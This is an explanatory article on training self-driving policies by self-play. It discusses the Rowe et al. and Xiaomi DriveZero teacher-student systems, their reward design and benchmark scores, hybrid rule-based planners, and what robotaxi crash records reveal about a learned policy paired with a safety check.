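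In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) deal with this in stages. They first train a small "teacher" by self-play on the usual list of objects, using an approach adapted from Gigaflow. A larger "student" then drives every car in a simulator that draws the world as simple coloured boxes. The student learns to copy the path the teacher would take in each situation the student gets into. Finally, the researchers adapt the student's vision to real camera images and leave its planning unchanged.

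The student drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic images from recorded scenes. It scored 38.5 out of 100, slightly above the 38.1 of the best comparable system trained on human trajectories. But the student completed only about half of each route on average. Self-play can therefore compete with imitation on this test, but neither method produces a dependable driver.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car division, also describes a teacher that trains a camera-based student. The teacher started from random behaviour and trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. By default, the traffic around it consists of recorded and rule-based vehicles. Self-play made little difference on the nuPlan benchmark, which the Xiaomi team attributes to nuPlan's use of IDM traffic. The team says it uses self-play for real-world deployment because self-play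 exposes the policy to more natural interactions.

The teacher's reward at each step is

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\left(g_t+\frac1{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\right)$$

The term $h_t$ is a penalty for serious events that end the drive, and $d_t$ is 1 when one occurs. The term $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal, and the six scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, measure safety, compliance and comfort. Because the reward multiplies these scores, a car that scores 0 on one can't make up for it with the others. The value network predicts each part of the reward separately, so the noise from rare crashes doesn't have to obscure the other parts.

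The camera-based student scored 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, where human drivers scored 94.8. But the humans scored 100 for both avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while the student scored 99.2 and 99.4. The student's overall score was higher because it scored 92.5 for progress, compared with 87.5 for the humans. Whether that makes it a better driver depends on how much progress should count against a collision, which designers also have to decide when they set a crash penalty.

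Results that beat recorded humans on nuPlan also need careful interpretation. In reactive traffic, the recorded human path scored 80.3 on the main set of scenes and the Xiaomi teacher scored 94.3. But the human path is replayed, so it can't adjust as a real driver would when other cars behave differently. Distelzweig and colleagues add that simple lane following with collision checks is enough to score competitively on those scenes.

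### Searching before acting

The Xiaomi teacher can also compare several actions before choosing one. It takes the action its policy favours and up to 63 random alternatives from the same policy. It simulates each for five steps, or about a second, on the assumption that other vehicles keep turning and accelerating as they are now. The score for each action is

$$S=\sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\gamma^\ell r_\ell+\gamma^5V(o_5)$$

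where $V(o_5)$ is the value network's estimate of everything after the simulated second. If the simulated drive ends in a crash, the score leaves out everything that would have followed. The car switches to an alternative only if its score is higher by at least 0.03, since smaller differences may be noise.

Searching over alternatives raised the average score across six nuPlan tests from 93.01 to 93.57. The gain was only 0.11 with seven alternatives, and searching made almost no difference in the most difficult reactive test.

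The search resembles a shield but doesn't guarantee safety. It uses the same reward and value network as training, so a crash that was penalised too lightly in training is still penalised too lightly when the car compares its options. The search also never rejects an action outright, so if every option ends in a crash, the car still takes one of them.

Distelzweig and colleagues combine learning and rules the other way round. Their hybrid planner normally follows a rule-based planner that can't change lanes. If all 15 of that planner's options would cause a crash, take the car off the road or make no progress, the learned policy takes over. The software simulates the policy's leading options for a second and scores them before the policy acts.

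In interactive scenes with a mix of driving styles, the hybrid scored 56.7 out of 100, compared with 51.5 for the learned policy alone and 24.6 for the rules alone. Any failure to reach the goal counts as zero, so these scores can't be converted into crash rates. They do suggest that rules can still improve a policy trained by large-scale self-play.

### What a robotaxi's record can show

Robotaxis drive among people who react to them, which no simulated test can fully reproduce. But their crash rates reflect the whole system, including the sensors, the driving policy, any safety checks and the choice of streets. Waymo, for example, trains its driving model end to end but also has a separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory.

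Suppose two companies build such cars.

| | Careful policy, weak check | Reckless policy, strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between dangerous proposals | 100,000 km | 1,000 km |
| Dangerous proposals the check misses | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Distance between dangerous manoeuvres on the road | 1 million km | 1 million km |

The two policies would have similar road records, although one is a hundred times more dangerous than the other. The companies could tell them apart by counting how often the check intervenes. A crash rate also doesn't show whether a policy learned mostly from human examples or from trial and error.

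A company with a large fleet can measure the safety of the whole system fairly quickly. If 1,000 cars each drove 200 kilometres a day, they would cover 2.4 million kilometres in 12 days. Driving that far without a police-reported crash would be good evidence that their crash rate is no higher than the US rate. Similar evidence about deaths would take 300 million miles (about 480 million kilometres), or more than six years of driving, and the company would probably change the software many times in that period. The comparison with human drivers also has to use the same kinds of streets and the same definition of a crash.

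A good record for a car like Waymo's would be evidence that a learned policy and a separate check can work well together. It would be much weaker evidence about naive reinforcement learning, in which nothing checks the policy. Engineers could estimate how the policy would do alone by simulating what would have happened after each blocked proposal, but the result would again depend on how the simulated drivers react.
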